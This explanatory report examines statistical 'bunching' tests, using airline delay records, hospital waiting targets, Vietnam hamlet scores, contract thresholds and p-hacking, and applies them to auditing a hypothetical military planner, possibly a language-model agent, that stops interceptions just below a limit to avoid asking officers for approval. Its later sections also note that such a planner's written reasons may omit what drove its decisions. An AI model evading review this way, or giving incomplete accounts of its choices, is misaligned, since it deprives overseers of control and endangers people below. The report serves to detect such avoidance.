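Some accounts were missing from the Spanish data because firms had filed them late or on paper, and statisticians at Spain's central bank judged these firms to be less transparent on average. The researchers also dropped about 7 per cent of firms because their figures were unreliable. If firms that hide revenue are more likely to have missing or unreliable accounts, the estimate is too low. An auditor who discards incomplete military logs might likewise exclude the units that most need examining.

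### Airline delays and who records the time

Since 1987 the US Department of Transportation has ranked large airlines by the share of their flights that arrive at least 15 minutes late. A flight that is 14 minutes late counts as on time. In *Quality Disclosure and Gaming*, Forbes, Lederman and Tombe (2011) used the department's flight records to test whether airlines took advantage of this cutoff.

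Some airlines recorded arrivals automatically with onboard equipment, some had staff enter the times by hand, and some did both. In 1998, delays at the fully automatic airlines formed a smooth distribution with no spike at 14 minutes. Where staff entered the times, delays spiked at multiples of five, and almost 10 per cent of flights had a delay of exactly zero. Across all ten airlines over a longer period, the spikes generally fell at multiples of five, but one fell at 14 minutes instead of 15. Rounding cannot explain this, because someone rounding to the nearest five minutes would write 15.

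Forbes and colleagues then predicted each flight's delay when it landed, by adding its usual taxi time to its landing time. They tested whether flights predicted to just miss the 15-minute cutoff arrived earlier than predicted. The table uses figures for 1995 to 2000 from Forbes, Lederman and Tombe's *Online Appendix to "Quality Disclosure Programs and Internal Organizational Practices"*. It covers flights with a predicted delay of 16 to 17 minutes and gives the increase in their chance of arriving exactly two minutes earlier than predicted, compared with flights predicted to be less than 10 minutes late.

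| Airline | How it recorded arrivals | Staff bonus tied to the ranking | Increase in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Southwest | By hand | No | 13.7 |
| Continental | Both ways | Yes | 12.0 |
| TWA | Both ways | Yes | 11.9 |
| America West | By hand | No | 5.8 |
| Alaska | By hand | No | 4.9 |
| Delta | Both ways | No | 2.6 |
| Northwest | Automatically | No | 2.4 |
| American | Automatically | No | 1.8 |
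| United | Automatically | No | 1.3 |
| US Airways | Automatically | No | 1.2 |

The four airlines that record arrival times automatically are at the bottom of the ranking. Southwest is at the top, although it paid no bonus, because its staff entered the times themselves. In data for 2002 to 2008, its increase was 7.4 points while staff entered the times and 0.4 points after it switched to automatic recording. The aircraft had probably not been arriving at the times staff wrote down.

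Southwest's handwritten times also contained ordinary rounding. Flights with a predicted delay of 12 to 13 minutes were 7.8 percentage points more likely to have a recorded delay two minutes shorter, which made it 10 minutes, although no rule changed at that point. The switch to automatic recording removed both this harmless rounding and the suspicious cluster, so an auditor should treat hand-entered counts separately from automatic ones.

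The cluster at Continental and TWA was partly real. Continental began paying each full-time employee $65 for every month in which the airline ranked in the top five, and TWA introduced a similar bonus in 1996. The researchers could not observe which of these airlines' aircraft recorded times automatically, so they classed an aircraft as manual if more than 5 per cent of its flights in any year had a delay of exactly zero.

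The increase was 15.6 points on Continental's manual aircraft and 10.4 on its automatic ones. For TWA after the bonus began, the figures were 22.9 and 11.9. Staff could not misreport an automatically recorded time, so unless the researchers had misclassified a large number of aircraft, many of those flights must really have reached the gate sooner. In the 2011 version of the study, Continental's flights with a predicted delay of 15 to 16 minutes took 13 per cent less time to taxi in, or about 47 seconds less. Airlines presumably did this by reassigning gates and ground crews, according to the American Economic Association's *How do firms respond to quality disclosure requirements?* (2015). Forbes and colleagues found no sign that other flights had to wait longer as a result, but could not rule it out.

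In the 2011 version, three later bonus schemes, at American, US Airways and United, had no such effect. They paid only for first or second place, at a time when the ranking included more airlines and two Hawaiian carriers almost always came first. Employees at American and US Airways earned no bonuses in the first year. Clustering therefore depended on whether the people at the gate had something to gain. For a planner, the comparable incentives come from how its training penalised delay and whether superiors count a unit's requests for approval against the unit.

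The prediction at landing is also a useful model for a military audit, because it needs no second limit and no comparison unit. With an hour left in a window, an auditor could predict the final number of interceptions from the count so far and the objects on radar. Suppose the planner leaves more objects alone than usual when the predicted total is 21 to 23, but not when it is 17 or 30. A shortage of interceptors would not easily explain this pattern, because a shortage should matter most at 30. Forbes and colleagues used the same logic. Airlines had more reason to hurry a flight that was an hour late than one that was 15 minutes late, yet Continental saved the most taxi time near the 15-minute threshold.

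### When a cluster comes with better results

Hospitals in England are required to admit, discharge or transfer 95 per cent of emergency department patients within four hours of arrival (98 per cent before November 2010). In 2011/12, a hospital that missed this target in a given week had to pay about $300 for each patient who waited longer than four hours, more than twice the average payment it received for treating a patient.

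Gruber, Hoe and Stoye (2019), in *Saving Lives by Tying Hands*, found a very large spike in waiting times at the four-hour target. Comparing the recorded times with a fitted distribution, they estimated that the target shortened affected patients' waits by an average of 21 minutes, or 8 per cent. For patients whose waits it brought below four hours, the reduction was 59 minutes. Among affected patients, deaths within 30 days fell by 14 per cent and deaths within a year by 3 per cent.

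The target also led doctors to admit more patients to wards, because admission stops the clock. These extra patients received little treatment there, which suggests that many were admitted only to meet the target. Their admissions still raised the government's payments for inpatient care by about 5 per cent. The spike at four hours therefore included both patients who received faster care and patients who were only moved to a ward.

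Gruber and colleagues compared groups of patients to find out whether shorter waits or changes in admissions had saved lives. The target shortened waits by different amounts depending on the severity of patients' conditions, but had a similar effect on their chances of admission. Its effect on admissions differed between crowded and uncrowded times on the wards, while its effect on waits hardly did. The fall in deaths varied with severity but not with crowding, so shorter waits were the more likely cause.

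The mortality estimate assumes that the patients hospitals hurried through were not healthier to begin with. Gruber and colleagues found little difference in recorded characteristics, but doctors may have noticed things they did not record. The researchers also could not check their fitted distribution against waiting times from before the target, because there were no systematic data.

Suppose drones need approval to search for more than 60 minutes, and many flights end at 58. The operators may have learned to search faster, or they may be landing each drone and relaunching it to restart the clock. The flight times look the same in both cases. If the 58-minute flights cover as much ground as longer ones used to and miss no more targets, the limit has probably made the searches more efficient. If another flight leaves for the same area within minutes, the operators are probably splitting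 longer flights.

### A bombing score that nobody could aim at

During the Vietnam War, the US military used a computer to grade the security of South Vietnamese hamlets. *Nation Building Through Foreign Intervention* (Dell and Querubin, 2017) used these grades to study the effects of bombing. The study is a rare case in which outsiders could examine how a numerical threshold influenced the use of military force.

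From July 1969, American advisers and South Vietnamese officials collected answers to 169 questions about the security, politics and economy of each hamlet. The computer processed the answers in four steps:

1. It sorted most of the questions into 19 groups. For each group, it began by treating five security classes as equally likely, then used Bayes' rule to update their probabilities. To do this, it had tables of how likely each answer was in a hamlet of each class.
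2. It gave the classes 1 to 5 points, with 5 for very secure, and calculated the average weighted by probability.
3. It rounded this average to a whole number, so that 4.4999 became 4 and 4.5001 became 5.
4. It combined the 19 rounded numbers, two or three at a time, into one grade from A to E.

For each hamlet, planners received only the final grade, which was one of several factors they used to allocate the week's planned air strikes. Two hamlets with nearly the same answers could receive different grades. Dell and Querubin compared hamlets on either side of the nearest threshold. In the following quarter, the share of months with air or artillery fire near populated areas was 5.4 percentage points higher for hamlets just below the threshold, compared with an average of 28 per cent. Since the grades did not seem to affect where ground troops went, they attribute most of this difference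 to air strikes. They found that the bombing strengthened the insurgency.

The comparison would be misleading if advisers had adjusted their answers to push particular hamlets over a threshold. A density test found no jump at the thresholds. A null result is weak evidence on its own, but there was also good reason to expect no manipulation. The computer never printed or saved the unrounded scores, and calculating them required one of the most powerful machines of the time. The military also kept the probability tables secret from the advisers. An adviser could make a hamlet look safer, but could not tell whether one more favourable answer would change its grade.

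In other checks, Dell and Querubin found that hamlets just above and below a threshold had received similar amounts of fire before the computer graded them. The thresholds affected later strikes only once planners had the grades. During a 1969 pilot, when the computer calculated the grades but the military did not distribute them, being just below a threshold made no significant difference to later strikes (−1.6 percentage points, with a standard error of 1.9).

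A commander could copy the pilot by having the log record a new limit for several months before the planner or its operators have any information about it. Those months would show how many windows end at each count when nobody can respond to the limit. Comparing them with later months would still depend on the enemy behaving similarly after the limit takes effect.

Hiding a limit permanently is harder, because a planner cannot comply with a limit of 20 if it has not been given that number. But a separate program could send windows to an officer for review when their count reaches a number that changes at random, say between 15 and 25. No single count would then be safe to aim for, although a planner that learns from experience might still reduce its activity across the whole range.

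Secrecy also does not prevent general exaggeration, which a density test would not detect. David Donovan, a former adviser, claimed in a memoir that advisers inflated their answers over time to feign progress. If they had all done so, the whole distribution would have shifted without a jump at any threshold. Dell and Querubin point out that scores tended to worsen in the period they studied, which is some evidence against widespread inflation.

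The study was possible only because the raw answers had survived on computer tapes that a court had subpoenaed in a lawsuit involving IBM. The researchers found the probability tables in uncatalogued documents at an army base. With the answers and the tables, they could reproduce every rounded score and calculate how far each hamlet had been from a threshold, which the final grades alone did not show. If a military limit applies to a calculated number, such as expected civilian deaths, the same kind of test requires a log of the inputs and the formula as well as the result.

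### Defence contracts near a price threshold

The US Department of Defense must advertise contracts publicly if it expects them to exceed $25,000. In *Competition under Incomplete Contracts and the Design of Procurement Policies*, Carril, Gonzalez-Lira and Walker (2025) studied awards between $10,000 and $40,000. Advertising raised the number of bids by about 60 per cent and lowered prices by 6 per cent, but it made cost overruns 7 per cent and delays 8 per cent more likely.

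The distribution of contract values had breaks near the threshold, which Carril and colleagues used to estimate how much advertising lowers prices. These breaks do not by themselves measure avoidance, because the rule applies to the price an office expects, while the data contain the price it finally agreed to pay. Suppose an office expects to pay $26,000 and advertises the contract as required. If the resulting competition lowers the price by 6 per cent, the record will show $24,440, which is just below the threshold even though the office followed the rule.

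Reviews of military strikes could also cause clustering just below a limit. Suppose a plan is expected to kill 32 civilians, the reviewing officer asks for a smaller bomb, and the final estimate is 28. If the log keeps only final estimates, strikes will cluster below a limit of 30 because the reviews are reducing expected deaths. An auditor would also need the estimates from before the review.

Federal contracts as a whole show clearer evidence of avoidance. *Rules Versus Discretion in Public Procurement* (Carril 2019) used the contract records of all US agencies from 2006 to 2016. Officials can follow simplified procedures, with much less oversight, for contracts below a threshold value. The number of contracts spiked just below this threshold and dropped sharply above it, and several tests suggested that officials had not simply split larger contracts. The Department of Defense accounts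 for more than half of federal procurement spending, so it probably contributed to the spike, but these results do not show by how much.

In 2011 the government raised the threshold from $100,000 to $150,000. Carril estimates that this led to more than 4,000 additional contracts a year, or 7.5 per cent of all contracts between $50,000 and $300,000. Under the lower threshold, officials had apparently given up some purchases rather than go through the full procedure, and those purchases do not appear in the records at any price. A log with one row per strike would likewise omit strikes that a commander abandoned to avoid asking for approval, so the excess of strikes below the limit would understate the limit's effect.

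Carril's results also give reason not to infer bad motives from a large spike. Contracts under the stricter rules performed worse afterwards. In Carril's economic model, the rules cost the two parties an average of $12,800 per contract, and officials who shared their agency's aims handled over 82 per cent of transactions. These estimates depend on the model's assumptions, but they show how a strong cluster could come mainly from conscientious officials who want to avoid paperwork.

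### Why airstrikes seemed to kill exactly 30 people

The best-known claim of clustering at a limit in military action is probably one from 2009 about the war in Afghanistan. An anonymous blogger, Security Crank, had collected 12 news reports in which airstrikes, or occasionally artillery, killed exactly 30 suspected Taliban. AlterNet's *Why Do Airstrikes in Afghanistan Keep Killing Exactly 30 People?* linked this number to a rule that the US military had reportedly used in 2003, which required approval from the defence secretary, Donald Rumsfeld, or President George W. Bush for any strike expected to kill more than 30 civilians. The article suggested that commanders were still working to that limit.

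The rule is plausible, although AlterNet's evidence for it goes back to one person, Marc Garlasco, who had been the Pentagon's chief of high-value targeting. He described the rule to Salon in 2007. The Los Angeles Times repeated his description, and another blogger, Joshua Foust, linked to the Times article on Twitter.

The claim that strikes clustered at the limit has much weaker support, because the limit applied to the number of civilians planners expected to kill, while the 12 reports gave the number of Taliban fighters commanders believed they had killed. A strike that killed 30 fighters on an empty hillside might have been expected to kill no civilians. Even a perfect count of dead fighters therefore could not show whether planners had kept their estimates of civilian deaths below 30.

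Security Crank noticed the number 30 and collected examples of it, but did not count the reports of 28, 29, 31 or any other number. Suppose newspapers had printed 240 death tolls between 1 and 60, and half of them were multiples of ten. Each of the six round numbers would then appear in 20 reports on average, so twelve reports of exactly 30 would be fewer than expected.

Rounding is the obvious alternative explanation, since the tolls were field commanders' estimates. Tolls of 20, 40 and 50 could serve as placebo limits, but AlterNet gave no figures for them. Security Crank's interpretation was closer to this than to AlterNet's. The blogger took the number as a sign "either of ignorance or deliberate spin", which would mean the problem was in the reports rather than in the choice of strikes.

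The dates do not match either, because the rule was from 2003 and AlterNet offered no evidence that it still applied six years later under a different president. It was also unclear whether a strike with exactly 30 expected deaths needed approval. AlterNet wrote that strikes above 30 did and strikes below 30 did not, while Foust put the change between 30 and 31.

US military doctrine dropped fixed cut-off values for civilian casualties in 2018. An auditor of later strikes could not assume that 30 or any other number was in force, and would have to look for a limit in the orders for each operation.

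Where such a limit exists, a proper test would start with every strike that planners proposed, including those later refused or withdrawn. For each one, the auditor would need every estimate of civilian deaths, in order, and the weapon, aim point and time of day it assumed. Suppose 40 proposals began with estimates of 31 to 35, and 25 of them ended at 30 or below. If planners had chosen a smaller bomb or a quieter hour in 18 of these cases, the limit had probably made those strikes safer. In the other seven, only the estimate changed, so they would deserve a closer look, although new intelligence could have justified some of the changes.

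The auditor could also compare the estimates with the deaths investigators later confirmed. If strikes with estimates of 28 to 30 killed more civilians than expected, while strikes with estimates of 15 or 45 did not, planners had probably been lowering their figures to stay within the limit. This comparison requires investigators to examine all the strikes equally thoroughly. If they examine only those that the press reports, their sample will overrepresent the strikes with the worst outcomes.

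## What a flagged result would justify

A bunching test can flag a unit or a planner, but most flags could have an innocent explanation. The action an auditor may take next depends on how likely the flag is to be correct and how much harm a mistake would do.

### How likely a flagged unit is to be a true case

In the earlier example of 200 tests, 5 per cent of the cases were true, the tests caught 80 per cent of those, and the false alarm rate was 5 per cent. The auditor could expect 8 correct alarms and 9.5 false ones, so the probability that a flagged case is true is 8 / 17.5, or 46 per cent.

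A second, independent test of the same quality would leave about 6.4 true cases and 0.5 false ones, which raises the probability to 93 per cent. Both figures depend heavily on how common hugging is:

| Units that hug the limit | True case after one flag | True case after two independent flags |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 14% | 72% |
| 5% | 46% | 93% |
| 20% | 80% | 98% |

Nobody has measured this share for military units. *Catching Cheating Teachers* (Jacob and Levitt, 2002) estimates that staff cheated on standardised tests in 3 to 5 per cent of Chicago elementary school classrooms each year. That is only one organisation, but its staff, like those in military units, handled the records and had something to gain.

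The 5 per cent false alarm rate includes only false alarms that arise by chance. Launchers that hold 20 interceptors and enemies that send 20 drones can also cause false alarms. If they raise the rate to 15 per cent, a single flag is correct only 22 per cent of the time.

### Why two tests on the same log are rarely independent

The figure of 93 per cent assumes that an innocent unit that failed the first test is no more likely than any other innocent unit to fail the second. An excess-mass estimate and a density test on the same log don't meet this condition, because both respond to the same cluster of windows at 20. They also rely on the same model of normal activity. *Anomaly Is Not Causation* points out that a pattern can only be called improbable relative to a model of ordinary conduct. If the model behind both tests leaves out an enemy who sends drones in groups of 20, both will be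 wrong about the same units.

If half of the 9.5 false alarms come from such raids and always trigger the second test too, both tests flag about 5 innocent cases along with the 6.4 true ones. The probability that a case flagged twice is a true one is then 56 per cent instead of 93.

A second piece of evidence is stronger if it comes from a source unaffected by whatever could have caused an error in the first, such as the stock of interceptors, a replay of the planner or a report from a crew member. In Chicago, staff retested four classrooms because of anonymous tips, and Jacob and Levitt's method would not have picked any of them.

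### Strong evidence about groups, weak evidence about individuals

Economists use the term "forensic economics" for research that looks for hidden behaviour in data. Zitzewitz (2012), in *Forensic Economics*, surveys studies of teachers who cheat on exams, road builders who skimp on materials and violations of United Nations sanctions. Broulík (2020), in *What Is Forensic Economics?*, notes that Zitzewitz means work "carried out in order to advance the general understanding" of such behaviour, rather than to decide legal cases.

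One of Zitzewitz's studies, which Dartmouth summarises, shows why the difference matters. Ski resorts consistently report more snow than government weather stations, and the gap widens at weekends, when a good report attracts more visitors. This is strong evidence that resorts as a group exaggerate, but it doesn't show that a particular resort lied on a particular Saturday, when more snow may really have fallen on its slopes.

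Legal scholars disagree about whether a high probability alone can be enough to find against an individual. *The Case for Sensitivity* discusses a stadium event that 1,000 people attend, though only ten bought tickets. Any given spectator is 99 per cent likely to be a gatecrasher, yet convicting one on that figure alone seems wrong. *Statistical Evidence* (2022) argues instead that statistics should be able to support a conviction or a civil ruling without other evidence. A flag with a 46 per cent chance of being right would not be enough on either view.

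The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices financial markets, lost an insider-trading case built on statistical evidence by directed verdict, according to the law firm Holland & Knight (2022). It has had more success using statistical patterns to choose whom to investigate. A company that earns 24.4 cents a share can report 24, while one that earns 24.5 can report 25, so companies that nudge their earnings upwards will have unusually few 4s in the tenths place. According to CFO Dive, the SEC built an enforcement programme on the frequency of that digit. The charges that followed concerned specific accounting entries, which investigators could check.

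Even a result that is very unlikely to arise by chance does not prove wrongdoing. In one case, the SEC calculated that an investment adviser's own account had less than a one-in-a-trillion probability of receiving its share of profitable trades by chance. In *Counterarguments to SEC Statistical Analysis in Enforcement Actions and Inquiries*, on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, the economist Tiago Duarte-Silva and the lawyer Nicolas Morgan reply that advisers may follow riskier strategies with their own money than with their clients'. They are writing for firms that face such charges, but the logic is sound. Similarly, a small launcher may be the cause of a spike at 20 that chance cannot explain.

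### A caution from academic journals

Economists have run similar tests on their own field's published research. Researchers usually call a result significant if its *p-value*, the probability of a result at least that extreme when there is no real effect, is below 0.05. *Star Wars* (Brodeur, Lé and colleagues, 2013) covers 50,078 tests from 641 articles in three leading economics journals. Those tests had too few p-values between 0.10 and 0.25 and too many slightly below 0.05.

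Journals could have caused part of this pattern by rejecting papers with weak results. Brodeur and colleagues assume that journals never prefer a weaker result to a stronger one, in which case rejections alone could not leave a gap in the middle of the distribution. They conclude that researchers chose versions of their analysis that came out significant, and that this accounts for 10 to 20 per cent of the results with p-values between 0.0001 and 0.05. On that estimate, anyone who picked one of these results at random and accused its author would be wrong at least four times in five.

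Later work suggests that such tests also often miss p-hacking. Elliott, Kudrin and Wüthrich (2022), in *The Power of Tests for Detecting p-Hacking*, simulated a literature with no real effect, in which half of the researchers searched for a low p-value by changing the control variables. When these researchers stopped searching once they got below 0.05, a density test detected the p-hacking in 26 per cent of simulations. When they tried every version and reported the lowest p-value, the test detected it in only 5 per cent, no more than the false alarm rate. The best of the six tests detected it in 70 per cent of simulations in the first case but did no better than the density test in the second.

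The density test's detection rate rose sharply, to above 95 per cent in both cases, once significant results were ten times as likely to be published. Most of those detections would be due to the journals rather than the researchers. An auditor could similarly blame the planner for a pattern that somebody else had created by removing records from the log.

If the auditor's test caught only 26 per cent of units hugging the limit instead of 80, the probability that a flagged unit was a true case would fall from 46 to 21 per cent. If it caught only 5 per cent, a flag would carry no information.

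Passing the test would not clear a unit either. Faridani (2025) proves in *When is p-hacking detectable?* that some manipulation leaves no trace in the distribution. If every researcher runs two tests and reports the larger result, and the true effects vary smoothly enough, the published results have the same distribution as those of honest researchers who study larger effects, so no test of the distribution can tell the two apart, however many results it includes.

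### Responses in proportion to the evidence

Jacob and Levitt's work in Chicago shows how to investigate a flagged result. In spring 2002, the school district retested 117 classrooms three to four weeks after the original exam, using a different version and specially trained staff. Seventy-six were under suspicion. The others were a comparison group, some chosen at random and some because their scores had risen sharply without suspicious answers.

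In reading, the most suspicious classrooms lost 16.2 points on the retest, more than a typical pupil gains in a year. The random group lost 2.3 points, a figure that combines reading and maths, and classrooms with large but unsuspicious gains improved slightly. Without these comparisons, a school could have blamed the drop on pupils not trying on a test that did not count. The district then opened investigations into 29 classrooms.

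An audit of planners could follow a similar path, starting with the record, which the auditor can check without accusing anyone. The auditor would check whether the orders set the limit at 20, whether the stock of interceptors matches the log and whether officers refused requests. These checks take little time and can remove most of a cluster. In the earlier example, accounting for 14 refused requests reduced an excess of 19 windows to 5.

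If the cluster remains, the auditor can re-run the planner with a higher limit or faster approval. This is close to the independent second test in the calculation, because a raid of exactly 20 drones produces 20 interceptions under any limit. If the plans stay the same, the software is less likely to be the cause, but a commander could still have caused the cluster by changing its settings.

People should then review a sample of windows by hand. Among the 40 pooled planners, 420 windows ended at 20 interceptions, 225 more than predicted. If hugging caused the whole excess, a random sample of 30 of these windows should contain about 16 in which the planner left threatening objects alone and sent no request. If reviewers find only two, the cluster probably has another cause. Reviewers should also get 30 windows that ended at 15 interceptions, mixed in with the others and with all totals hidden,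 so that they don't see avoidance just because they expect it.

Changing the limit, or the procedure around it, comes last because it affects the defence itself. If officers approve nearly every request after a long wait, a faster procedure or a higher limit may remove the reason to avoid requests. If they often refuse, the headquarters could have officers review a random share of the windows that end at 18 to 20, which would make stopping short less useful. Neither change requires a finding about anyone's motives, and the headquarters can reverse both.

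Disciplining a commander is harder to undo and needs evidence about that commander, such as messages or a record of who changed the planner's criteria. The auditor should also publish the flagged cases in which no misconduct was found. Griffin and Kruger (2024), in *What is Forensic Finance?*, ask the same of researchers who study financial misconduct, because a field that reports only its shocking findings gives a false picture of how common misconduct is.

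### What intent can mean for a planner

A commander intends to avoid review if they know that a 21st interception needs approval and stop at 20 for that reason. It is less clear what intent means for a software planner. Somebody may have written the aim into its instructions, in which case the intent is that person's. Or training may have left the planner with a tendency to give up interceptions that involve a wait. An auditor can test for this tendency by replaying the scenario with a shorter wait, without deciding whether software can intend anything.

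A planner built on a language model may also write out reasons for its decisions. A sentence about avoiding the officer would be useful evidence, but its absence would prove little, because written reasons can leave out something that influenced the decision.

The harm often doesn't depend on what caused the clustering. In the notch example, the planner left between 19 and 57 objects alone in a year without any officer having a say. The people below were in the same danger whether a commander had planned this or a developer had set the penalty for delay too high. But a planner that stops at 18 and asks for approval may produce an obvious cluster without harming anyone.

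Regulators already act on this basis. The SEC's earnings programme led to a case against Rollins, an American pest-control company that had made accounting entries without adequate documentation and reported earnings of 25 cents a share. The SEC did not allege that the company or its finance chief acted intentionally, but the penalty was the programme's highest so far, according to Shearman & Sterling's *SEC Announces Settled Enforcement Action Alleging Management Of Earnings Figures*. A military authority could similarly hold a unit responsible for poor logs or for ignoring a known cluster.

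Intent still matters for blame and for choosing a remedy. Developers can correct a badly chosen penalty, but a commander who wants to escape review may find another way around a new limit.

### Whether to announce limits and tests

Tax authorities usually keep their rules for selecting audits secret. Italy disclosed its rule under the Sector Studies, a scheme for small firms and the self-employed. Shortly before the tax season, the authority gave each firm software that calculated how much revenue a business like it should have. Firms that declared at least that amount were exempt from audits under the scheme.

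*Audit Rule Disclosure and Tax Compliance* (Di Gregorio and Paradisi, 2022) analyses more than 26 million of these declarations from 2007 to 2016. Many firms declared almost exactly the amount that earned the exemption, and this clustering was stronger where tax evasion was more common. Even so, the researchers estimate that average declared revenues were 6.3 to 7.7 per cent higher than they would have been with secret thresholds. The estimate relies on a model of how firms would have judged their audit risk without knowing the threshold.

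A reform provides more direct evidence. From 2011, starting with some sectors, the authority gave firms above the threshold more protection and promised closer scrutiny of those below it. Firms moved towards the threshold from both sides. *Audit Rule Disclosure and Tax Compliance* (Di Gregorio, Paradisi and Sartori, 2024), a later version of the study, reports that the movement from below was larger. Over six years, average declared revenues in the affected sectors rose by about 12 per cent and profits by 16.2 per cent.

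These results do not carry over directly to a limit of 20 interceptions. Italian firms got lighter scrutiny by declaring more, as the tax authority wanted, whereas a planner gets it by stopping early, like the Spanish firms that reported less revenue to stay below €6 million. A closer military equivalent would use radar tracks to predict how many requests for approval a unit should have sent, and exempt units that sent at least that many from routine audits. Units would then benefit from asking, although officers might have to handle some needless requests.

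Units need to know the limit, but the details of the audit can stay secret. A test is less effective when units know it in advance. An oversight body could announce that it audits logs and list the records that units must keep, but deposit its exact tests with an outside party before it receives any data. This would also prevent the auditor from choosing a test after seeing the results.

Announcing that audits take place may deter some avoidance without any finding against an individual. *Forensic Finance* (Ritter, 2008) describes a case in which researchers noticed that certain prices were missing from a financial market. The practice behind the pattern stopped abruptly as soon as the findings became public. The pattern was only circumstantial evidence, but it led to investigations and settlements of more than $1 billion.
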